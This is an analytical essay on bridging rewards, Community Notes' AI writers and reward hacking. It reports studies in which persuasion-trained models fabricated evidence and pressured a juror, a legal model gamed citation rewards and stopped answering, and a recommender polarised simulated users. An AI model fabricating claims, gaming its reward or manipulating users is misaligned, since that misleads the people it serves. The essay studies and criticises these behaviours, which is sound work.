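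Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points with a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, and the larger raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 86 points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

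The juror's scepticism made the problem worse. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of cases when trained against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases when trained against a stubborn one. Honest methods worked too, since logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over false information.

The models seem to have invented some claims by mistake rather than to deceive. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims that models had invented were true. Given the same set of claims, versions from later in training accepted more of them as true, especially when asked in the middle of an argument. Yet any given version found it easier to identify claims as false if they had been invented later in training.

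The researchers then tried telling the models which strategies were acceptable. Before training began, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Adding honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45% and 16%. Most of this benefit disappeared as the models trained for persuasion. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it.

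A penalty for each unacceptable strategy worked better, cutting their use by 57% and 55%. Combining the penalty with the honest examples cut their use by 72% and 61%. Pressure tactics fell more than false or distorted claims. Persuasive power also fell. With the penalty alone, training increased the change in the juror's belief by only 27% and 26%, compared with roughly 75% and 130% in the original runs, which used a plainer prompt.

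Training the models to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at detecting them but hardly changed how they argued. A model can evidently detect a false claim and still make it if the reward favours doing so.

This experiment is probably the strongest argument for opposed raters, because a trial normally has an opposing side. A defence lawyer who knew the evidence would have pointed out the invented claims, and the prosecutor would have lost credibility. Raters from the party that a false note attacks could play the same role.

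However, the stubborn juror was sceptical too, and that didn't help because the juror had no independent way to check. Suppose an invented statistic raises a sceptic's chance of approving a note from 30% to 60% if taken on trust, but lowers it to 5% if looked up. Inventing the statistic then raises the average chance of approval unless more than about 55% of sceptics look it up. Opposition protects a score only when it leads people to check. Otherwise, a bridging reward could increase the incentive to fabricate, because it makes sceptics' approval so valuable.

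### Looking competent

Two experiments on legal reasoning used software instead of people to calculate the reward. The experiments are still relevant to human approval because people with little time also judge expertise by its outward signs.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

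Before training, 90% of the model's responses ended with an answer in the required format, and afterwards only 11% did. The model had not simply forgotten the law, because when it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, though this is based on only about 35 answers. The software stopped every response at 256 tokens. Since the reward kept favoring length, responses grew to that limit and probably ran out of room for the final line. Sahoo and Shenk used one model, one training run and a deliberately crude reward, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about other systems.

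Raters from any camp would have noticed that the answer was missing. The accompanying proof suggests a more worrying possibility for bridging. A model loses nothing by never answering if its reward depends only on surface features and includes no penalty for failing to answer. A bridging reward might go further and favour evasion. When people disagree about whether a politician lied, either a "yes" or a "no" annoys one camp, while a well-sourced discussion that reaches no verdict may annoy neither. In terms of the earlier model of approval, evasion removes the answer's partisan appeal but also its true value.

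Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, started with a more sensible reward, the share of cited statutes that really exist. Training raised it from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right law only rose from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat citations. Citations per response rose from 3.2 to 12.5, and the model mentioned each correct and relevant statute almost five times. A response with two real citations and one fake scores 2/3, but adding nine repeats of the real ones raises the score to 11/12 without removing the fake.

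To fix this, they kept testing the model on the actual legal task, dropped the citation reward once the results stopped improving, and went back to the best version so far. The resulting model had a lower citation reward (0.761) but a better legal score (0.681). A developer could likewise use a bridging reward only while scores on a separate test of accuracy or understanding keep improving.

The separate test has to measure something different from the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect when the model only sounded expert, but the score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose with the reward and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones. For the same reason, approval from a second set of Democrats and Republicans would be a poor check on a bridging reward.

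### Combining reward models and limiting drift

Eisenstein and colleagues found that using an ensemble of several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Aouad and colleagues describe ensembles and other cautious scoring methods as ways to reduce overoptimisation.

An invented example shows what an ensemble can and can't fix. Three reward models score three answers out of ten.

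| Answer | Scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| Wrong, with an odd phrase that one model overrates | 9, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Wrong, with a confident tone that all three overrate | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

The first reward model alone would choose the answer with the odd phrase. Ranking answers by their lowest score rejects that answer, but selects the confident wrong answer instead of the correct one.

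To build a bridging ensemble, developers would train one reward model on each camp's ratings and score each answer by the lower of the two predictions. The ensemble should be much better than an ordinary one at rejecting answers that flatter one side, but it would still accept answers with a confident tone that both camps like. The two reward models could also share mistakes that the people in the two camps don't, particularly if developers built both from the same language model. None of the experiments described here tested such a pair, so its advantage over an ordinary ensemble is a prediction.

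The other common safeguard is to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence. This is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are most reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. For any given amount of drift, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

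Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the drift limit grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, because a tighter limit wastes information in the ratings and a looser one risks overoptimisation. This advice assumes that the ratings point towards the target. When they don't, even a tiny drift can do damage, because a small change in the right place can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, accuracy on a smaller test of 84 questions had already fallen from 0.500 to 0.333 when the KL divergence, which measures only how much the model has changed, was 0.007. A drift penalty was in force throughout.

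A drift limit also applies equally to every kind of change, so it would slow a model's progress towards accuracy as well as towards charming people across party lines.

Collecting new ratings during training has a better chance of separating the two. When people rate the model's latest answers, they can reject tricks that the old reward model scored highly, and developers can train a new reward model on their ratings. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with fresh ratings each time, would add β·d·log k to the final gold reward. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round. In a bridging system, the new ratings would have to come from both camps, and they would correct only the tricks that people in at least one camp can see through.

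## What has happened since AI began writing Community Notes?

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose Community Notes, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes that users see. X runs the largest of these programs itself and designed it to win approval from people who usually disagree. It is the closest thing so far to a real test of a trained model built to earn a high bridging score. Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones. But almost every measure of the notes' quality comes from the ratings that the programs are meant to win, so these measures can't show whether the notes' accuracy has kept up with their ratings.

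### Training a model on raters' reactions

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposed training AI writers on the ratings that contributors give to notes. Three of the nine researchers work on Community Notes at X. The method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, resembles RLHF, but its reward model predicts how several different kinds of users would rate a draft. Software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, and training adjusts the writer to produce drafts with higher expected intercepts.

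In the simplified scoring example from earlier, if we ignore the penalties, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.34. Suppose the reward model predicts that 95% of raters on the left and 45% on the right would approve of a draft. Its expected intercept is 0.70 − 0.34 = 0.36, just too low for the note to appear. A second draft has softer wording and a source that the right trusts, so the predictions change to 85% and 75%. The expected intercept rises to 0.46, so training makes drafts like this more common. The reward is the same whether the new source made the note more reliable or the softer wording removed its point.

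Li and colleagues warn that if approval isn't perfectly correlated with accuracy, a model could learn to write polished notes that mislead people, which they call "helpfulness hacking". The risk could grow as models get better at assembling respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. They also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

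To make drafts less bland, they propose rewarding novelty as well as the predicted score. They also suggest having one AI model criticise a note while another defends it, to help raters spot errors. Rewarding novelty doesn't make notes more accurate, though, and a debate helps only if volunteers take the time to read it.

*Supernotes* (2024) describes a way to optimize for the same bridging score without retraining the writer. A language model combines the existing notes on a post into many new drafts, and a scoring model selects the draft predicted to be most likely to win approval from people with different viewpoints. This is best-of-n sampling with a predicted bridging score. Recruited participants found the selected drafts more helpful than the best existing notes and rated them higher for sources, clarity and neutral language. The Community Notes algorithm also scored them higher. Selecting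 for predicted approval therefore did increase approval, but participants gave only their impressions of the notes and did not check whether the claims were true.

### How X's own writer works

AI writers' share of Helpful notes grew quickly once X admitted them. It averaged 11% in December 2025 and was about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. By May, eight accounts were writing half of Helpful notes. Outsiders didn't know that X ran most of these accounts until its engineers published a description of their system in the autumn. In September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists.

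The engineers' description is Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They call the system the Community Writer, and it works in five steps:

1. It collects posts that users have questioned. X sorts these into four feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000, and a post can enter it because one person asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether it was true.
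2. A model estimates how likely each post is to end up with a Helpful note from any writer, based on the post's content, its author's record and users' reactions. In the largest feed, the system drops 83% of posts at this step.
3. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and write up to three drafts each. One follows detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
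4. A scoring model picks the best draft from each version, and several filters decide whether to submit it. One filter is a Grok model trained to predict Helpful status. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
5. After submission, software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to reach Helpful status. It usually waits for five ratings but can act after three.

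Nearly every step is designed around the status a note will receive. The clearest exception is a filter that compares screenshots of a note's sources with the images in the post. If a note says that a video is from an older event, the source must show the same video. This filter checks accuracy, but only for posts with images or video. Both versions of Grok can also search the web and decline to write a note. But no part of the system is trained on independent verdicts about which notes were true.

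Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok's reward was the expected intercept that Li and colleagues proposed, or how far the extra training moved the model from its starting point. They report that over four weeks in June 2026, the system produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted about 40,000 and got Helpful status for about 3,600. Submitting one draft in six is fairly mild selection, far weaker than choosing one in 60,000, as in the overoptimisation experiments. If the Community Writer has learned to exploit raters' weaknesses, the extra training is a more likely cause than the selection among drafts.

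Early deletion saves raters' time but gives the first few raters a lot of influence. A small hostile group that rated quickly might get the Community Writer to withdraw a good note. The software counts left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning ratings separately, which should help it discount one-sided attacks, but with three ratings it has little data.

### How quotas reward caution

X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit based on the writer's hit rate. To calculate this rate, X subtracts the number of the writer's recent notes rated Not Helpful from the number with Helpful status, then divides by the total number of its recent notes. The limit rises much faster than the hit rate.

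| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

The last column is the product of the other two. An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes, so its net output of Helpful notes can rise twentyfold. This rule doesn't apply to human writers. Of their notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% become Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

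X cuts a writer to two notes a day if eight of the last ten verdicts on its notes were Not Helpful. The rule is meant to protect volunteers, whom AI programs could easily overwhelm with notes. But it also means that X selects AI writers in much the same way that training selects drafts, because the writers that please raters get to write more.

A developer can raise an AI writer's hit rate without improving its notes. Suppose that 15 of the writer's last 100 notes were rated Helpful, 5 were rated Not Helpful and the rest were undecided. The hit rate is (15 − 5)/100, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the writer deletes the five bad notes before raters reach a verdict, the hit rate becomes 15% and the limit rises to 200 notes a day, although readers see the same 15 notes. X keeps deleted notes in the total, so deleting notes that would have stayed undecided does not raise the rate.

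Another way to raise the hit rate is to avoid posts on which the two sides won't agree, since even a correct note counts as a failure for an AI writer with a quota if it doesn't appear. In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. People wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

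The model that chooses posts for the Community Writer has the same bias, because it learns from which posts earned a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues test it by counting how many posts with a Helpful human note it keeps. In the largest feed, filtering with the model lowers the share of those posts covered from 73.4% to 55.8%. A post like the one about Pratt never counts as a miss, because no note on it earned a Helpful rating.

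New AI writers must also pass a test on 50 notes before raters see their work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. The link check does not test whether the linked page supports the note.

### What the June figures measure

Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, while using 22% of all ratings. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes as all other writers combined. Its Helpful notes received 55% of the views. Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day has risen 86%.

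These results are impressive if the aim is to get notes approved. Miller and colleagues also treat them as evidence of quality, but this reasoning is circular. They define a low-quality outcome as a note that raters found Not Helpful or that its writer deleted, so a false note that both sides liked would count as a success.

Suppose two AI writers each propose 1,000 notes, and 100 from each reach Helpful status. Two of the first writer's Helpful notes contain a serious error, as do 20 of the second's. If raters react to both sets in the same way, the writers will have the same share of proposed notes, share of Helpful notes and use of ratings. A company's training could therefore raise the first writer's error rate to the second's without making any of these figures worse.

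Miller and colleagues cite the medical review that found that nearly all the vaccine notes it sampled were accurate. But people wrote those notes years before anyone trained a model on the ratings. The review showed only that Helpful status was a good proxy for accuracy on one subject at that time.

Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% have only AI notes. Miller and colleagues are also generous in taking this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note and saw no need for another. Some people probably were, but others may never have seen the post, or may not have wanted to compete with a program that had already published a note.

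### Better notes or better choices?

A high success rate can come from choosing easy posts, so it is an imperfect measure even of how much raters approve of the writing. Suppose a note of ordinary quality has a 20% chance of success on an easy post and a 5% chance on a hard one. A person who writes half their notes on each kind will succeed 12.5% of the time. A program that writes equally good notes but chooses easy posts nine times out of ten will succeed 18.5% of the time. Choosing posts well is useful because it saves effort, but it isn't evidence of better writing.

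Deletion probably explains much of why the Community Writer uses few ratings. A note deleted after five ratings takes very little of the volunteers' time, while a failed human note can keep collecting ratings for days.

Miller and colleagues partly allow for these differences. They compared only notes that had a verdict, had been withdrawn or had enough ratings to judge, and they simulated applying their deletion software to other writers. The Community Writer still had the highest share of Helpful notes. Its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Miller and colleagues did not adjust for which feeds each writer used.

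DiResta and the Indicator journalists looked at the same question and were less impressed. About 9% of the notes from X's accounts reach Helpful status, counting deleted notes. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. DiResta and the journalists attribute much of X's dominance to scale and access, since X can run Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay for both.

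Speed also helps the Community Writer, because an early note has more time to collect the ratings it needs. When the Community Writer and someone else both propose notes on a post, the Community Writer's is first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deletes.

### What outside evaluations found

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. They did not train it on ratings, but they filtered its drafts with X's scoring model. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

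| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful status, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpful status, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Helpful status, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Average score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Overall, AI notes earned Helpful status less often than human notes, largely because they arrived late. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. When Li and Bakker adjusted for this, the gap disappeared. Among raters who rated both AI and human notes, the AI notes had a higher average score, and the difference was statistically significant.

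On average, 90% of an AI note's ratings from politically neutral raters were Helpful, compared with 77% for a human note. AI notes were also ahead by 11 percentage points among left-leaning raters and by 6 among right-leaning ones. But these averages partly compare different people rating different posts. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time, a small but real advantage.

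Raters can also give reasons for their ratings, which help show what they like about AI notes. R Street published the reasons from 33.6 million ratings over the seven months to March 2026, as percentages of Not Helpful ratings. Because AI notes get fewer Not Helpful ratings, the table converts these figures to percentages of all ratings.

| Objection | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 16.1% | 15.0% |
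| Incorrect | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Opinion or speculation | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Argumentative or biased | 6.7% | 11.8% |

Raters were much less likely to object to the tone of AI notes, but only slightly less likely to call them incorrect. Li and Bakker found the same pattern when they compared notes on the same posts. Raters' objections to AI notes were less often about bias, speculation or poor sources, but errors made up a similar share of objections (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones, a difference that could easily be chance).

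This is roughly what we would expect if AI writers had increased shared appeal without changing true value. It doesn't prove that they did, because raters may miss errors and may tick "incorrect" when a note merely annoys them. A neutral tone also has some value of its own if it makes people more willing to read a correction.

The most common complaint was that the note wasn't needed. R Street found that many rejected AI notes were accurate but missed the point of the post. For example, one correctly explained where a meme character came from when the post was only a joke. Raters evidently catch this kind of mistake, which they can spot without doing research.

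R Street's main finding is that 88.8% of AI notes that reached a verdict were Helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. It treats these rates as a measure of quality, but they leave out notes that X's software blocked because their support was one-sided. If we count the roughly 15,500 blocked AI notes as failures, the AI success rate drops to 26%. R Street also predicts that about 6,200 more AI notes would become Helpful if every AI note with too few ratings got enough. At a 26% success rate, the number would be about 1,800. R Street does not give the number of blocked human notes, so we can't correct the comparison between AI and human notes.

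Li and Bakker used one measure of quality that doesn't depend on Community Notes raters. They used a database that grades news sources for factual reporting to score the websites that notes cited. The sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 out of 5, and those in human notes averaged 3.21. The database covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, partly because it doesn't grade social media posts. People often have a good reason to cite such posts, such as showing where a misleading clip came from.

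Better sources are encouraging, but a note can misreport a good source. There is little sign that AI writers could win approval by adding more links. Human notes with more links got better ratings, but the number of links made almost no difference to the ratings of AI notes.

The evidence on blandness is mixed. The AI notes in this study were less toxic than the human ones, but their wording was more negative and harder to read, so they weren't especially soothing. However, Li and colleagues were worried about models trained to maximise the score, unlike the one in this study.

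### Does human feedback correct the facts?

X has also tried involving people more in writing AI notes. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes publicly and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. The notes' scores generally improved with revision. They improved most after someone challenged the previous draft's main claim, especially if that person was an active contributor.

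This is some of the best evidence that the score responds to substance, because corrections to the main claim shouldn't matter so much if raters cared only about tone. But the evidence comes from only 285 revisions, and De and colleagues measured improvement by the note intercept, so they can't tell whether the new claims were right.

These notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, mostly because few contributors took part. They also tended to cover posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder to correct. Written objections contain information that ratings leave out, but they take more effort.

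### What checks on accuracy have turned up

None of these evaluations included an expert check of a random sample of visible AI notes, so the evidence on their accuracy comes mostly from individual cases.

The best-known error came from an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which in October 2025 proposed a note falsely saying that a recent news clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that he later deleted. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reports that Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote 1,143 notes between the start of September and mid-November 2025, more than any other contributor. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes the Boston error and reports numerous other AI notes that were wrong or missed important context,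 including two written as if Donald Trump were no longer president.

Raters blocked all three of these notes, which is evidence in the system's favour. But most people know who the president is, and many had seen the protest on the news, so these cases show that raters reject errors they can recognise. They are much weaker evidence that raters would reject a wrong statistic with a respectable-looking source. Journalists also have more trouble finding errors of that kind, so the lack of famous examples doesn't mean such notes are rare.

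AI writers make some errors because they can't read relevant sources. DiResta built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 midterms and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. If an election official explains a suspicious-looking video in a Facebook post, the program can't read the post and has to wait for a journalist to report the same facts. DiResta approves each note before submission, a safeguard that would be hard to maintain at 500 notes a day.

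The professional fact-checkers who took part in the study *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) share some of these concerns. They saw the appeal of faster notes but worried about factual errors and wanted people to review AI drafts. These are the opinions of people whose jobs are at stake, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI notes are wrong.

### X's reply

X's main reply is that AI writers can only propose notes, and people alone decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues call this a founding principle of the system. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator for its article *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number on X.

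Giving human raters the final say is a real protection. X can't publish a note just because its own model wrote it, and raters have no duty to favor the model's notes. But human judges also had the final say in the experiments where training made models better at defending wrong answers, so this protection doesn't stop a model from learning what persuades people. X also influences which notes people judge, since its software writes 41% of proposed notes and discards five out of six of its own drafts before proposing them.

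Coleman's evidence is weaker because the number of visible AI notes depends on both how many the programs propose and how much people like them. If proposals quadruple while the success rate falls by half, the number of visible notes doubles.

X already has most of what it would need for a better test. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a note from each version of Grok, provided both passed the filters. Independent fact-checkers could then judge each pair without knowing which note came from the version with extra training. If that version's notes won more approval but were no more accurate, the training would have improved only the proxy. About 320 notes from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 97% to 92%. The sample would need to include subjects on which left and right share misconceptions. Miller and colleagues report no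 such comparison.

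## How would creators and users change if a whole feed rewarded bridging?

Creators would probably learn to write for a bridging score, as they have for other rankings, and explaining themselves to the other side would rarely be the easiest way to raise it. No platform has ranked a whole feed by bridging long enough to show this, so the evidence comes from an earlier change at Facebook, formal models and Community Notes. The ranking model would also keep learning from users as they adjust to it. If developers reward the model for results over weeks or months, it could raise the score by changing users' tastes instead of finding better posts.

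### What Facebook rewarded in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, which is close to what supporters of bridging hope for. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show the effects of the change. The documents also showed a less public motive: people had begun to comment and share less.

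An internal points system gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. So 34 significant comments earned a post more points than 1,000 likes, even if the commenters were insulting one another.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. One was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching a wide audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

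Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, gave a fair summary of Goodhart's law when he told Hagey and Horwitz, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

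### How much did creators really change?

Much of this evidence is testimony from people with a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an incentive to blame the algorithm for it.

Outside data only partly support the complaints. A Washington Post report reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021) included the analytics firm Sotrender's analysis of Polish parties' posts. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares. However, Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already turned negative in 2015, after losing elections. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place.

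The American evidence is also mixed. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts rose to double those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. They consider the ranking change a possible cause. These figures show which posts spread, but not whether either party wrote differently.

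In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) sampled the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and forecast how much political content would have appeared there without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share must have risen because there were fewer posts about other things. If politics started at 18% of posts, its average over the decade, there were about 16% fewer non-political posts than expected in the first year.

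Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook's ranking had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed people. A simpler explanation is that non-political pages posted less once posting brought them fewer readers. Elections and the pandemic could also explain part of the later rise.

Creators don't always change how much they publish when a ranking changes. Facebook later reduced the reach of news, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 American news organisations fell but the number of posts did not. News organisations have other reasons to publish, and posting an article they have already written takes almost no effort.

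The evidence makes it likely that the 2018 change rewarded hostile posts and that some professionals responded within about a year, but it doesn't show how many did. It also doesn't show that creators would respond badly to bridging, because a score based on approval from both sides would not have rewarded a list that so many readers disliked.

### What could creators do instead?

Suppose a creator writes about immigration for readers on side A, and the feed starts ranking posts by the lower of the two sides' like rates. The table gives invented results for five ways the creator could respond.

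| Creator's response | Side A likes | Side B likes | Bridging score | Hours per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 12% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Switch to recipes | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| Borrow side B's language | 9% | 4% | 4% | 2 |
| Attack a company that both sides hate | 9% | 8% | 8% | 1 |
| Explain side A's reasons fairly | 7% | 5% | 5% | 5 |

All four changes score higher than carrying on as before, so the score does discourage one-sided posts. But the attack scores highest, and a creator could publish five attacks in the five hours it takes to produce one fair explanation.

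Borrowing the other side's language is the hardest response to judge. A Democrat who defends refugees by appealing to religious duty and orderly borders may have thought seriously about what Republicans value. Another might use the same words as a disguise, and readers couldn't tell the two apart by their likes.

The designer can change which response benefits creators most. If the feed ranked posts within topics, recipes would no longer be ranked against posts about immigration, and demoting hostility would lower the attack's rank. The explanation then scores higher than borrowed language, 5% to 4%, but takes more than twice as long to write. A limit on posts per author would help, since a creator who can place only one post has less reason to write quickly. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the Diverse Approval feed inserted at most one post from each source at a time, though probably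 for variety.

AI tools could change this calculation by making every response quicker to write. A creator might then need only minutes to produce a fair explanation or fifty versions of the attack.

### What formal models predict

Economists and computer scientists have modelled how creators compete for exposure in recommender systems. These models mostly cover engagement or diversity, so applying them to bridging takes some guesswork.

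*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can invest in both quality and gaming tricks. Users put up with tricks only in content that is good enough, so creators tend to increase the two together, and data from Twitter fit this pattern. This result is more hopeful than the earlier example of a writer who spends every hour polishing, because under bridging a creator might add a charming photograph to a careful explanation instead of replacing the explanation.

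But in the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators who use fewer tricks may also put less effort into quality. The model also shows that users can be worse off under engagement-based ranking than if the platform recommended posts at random.

Bridging could also make creators more alike. In *Performative Recommendation* (2023), creators change their items to suit the average tastes of the users who might see them, though doing so takes effort. A system can encourage variety by rewarding different creators for different changes. A bridging score that is the same for every user rewards all creators for the same kind of change, although a feed that also considers personal interests would weaken this effect.

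A mixed audience may not be enough to make people more moderate. In another model, from *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), people choose which opinion to post partly to be popular, and neutral people have a reason to take a side even when the platform shows posts to a representative audience. Matching posts to like-minded readers can reduce polarisation if few people see each post, because people then gain less from pretending to hold a different opinion.

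A bridging score would remove the reward for taking a side, but it could reward partisans for posing as moderates. That would be a problem if the goal is mutual understanding, because readers would see more agreeable posts from the other side and come away with a false idea of what its members believe.

A platform could look for such problems before launch. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), Hron, Krauth and colleagues propose simulating how creators would respond to a ranking and comparing the content it encourages with the content the designer wants. They also found that seemingly harmless technical choices can change creators' incentives. A simulation can include only the strategies its designer has allowed for, but it is much cheaper than discovering the problems on a live platform.

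### Would ordinary users become less partisan?

Users could change too, and Community Notes provides some evidence about raters. Twitter replaced majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022 and told contributors in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares notes and contributors from the months before and after the change.

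Contributors' rater factors became less clearly split into two camps, and a measure of how neatly people divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Meanwhile, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. People disagreed more often, but less along the usual lines. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain it.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to a system that rewarded agreement across camps. But Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave contributors a major new subject that did not divide Americans in quite the usual way, and the study did not separate notes by topic. Independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from after the switch, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be chance.

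These contributors were also judging short corrections. Someone scrolling through a feed may not notice a bridging score, let alone react differently because of it.

### Could the ranking model change its users?

A one-step ranker predicts how people will react to each post now and shows the posts with the best predicted reactions. Changing people's tastes would do little to raise its score, because today's score doesn't depend on next month's reactions. With long-horizon reinforcement learning, developers instead reward the system for its total score over many visits, so changing users becomes another way to increase the reward.

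Suppose political posts earn a bridging score of 3 points a day. Pet videos earn only 2 at first, but after ten days of them users lose interest in politics and the videos earn 5. A one-step ranker, which maximizes each day's score, keeps showing politics and earns 300 points over 100 days. A long-horizon ranker, which maximizes the total, can show pet videos from the start and earn 10 × 2 + 90 × 5 = 470, even though the posts are no better and users understand their opponents no better.

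In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that learned which political posts to show. It learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because they then responded more reliably to posts that matched their new views. Evans and Kasirzadeh called this user tampering.

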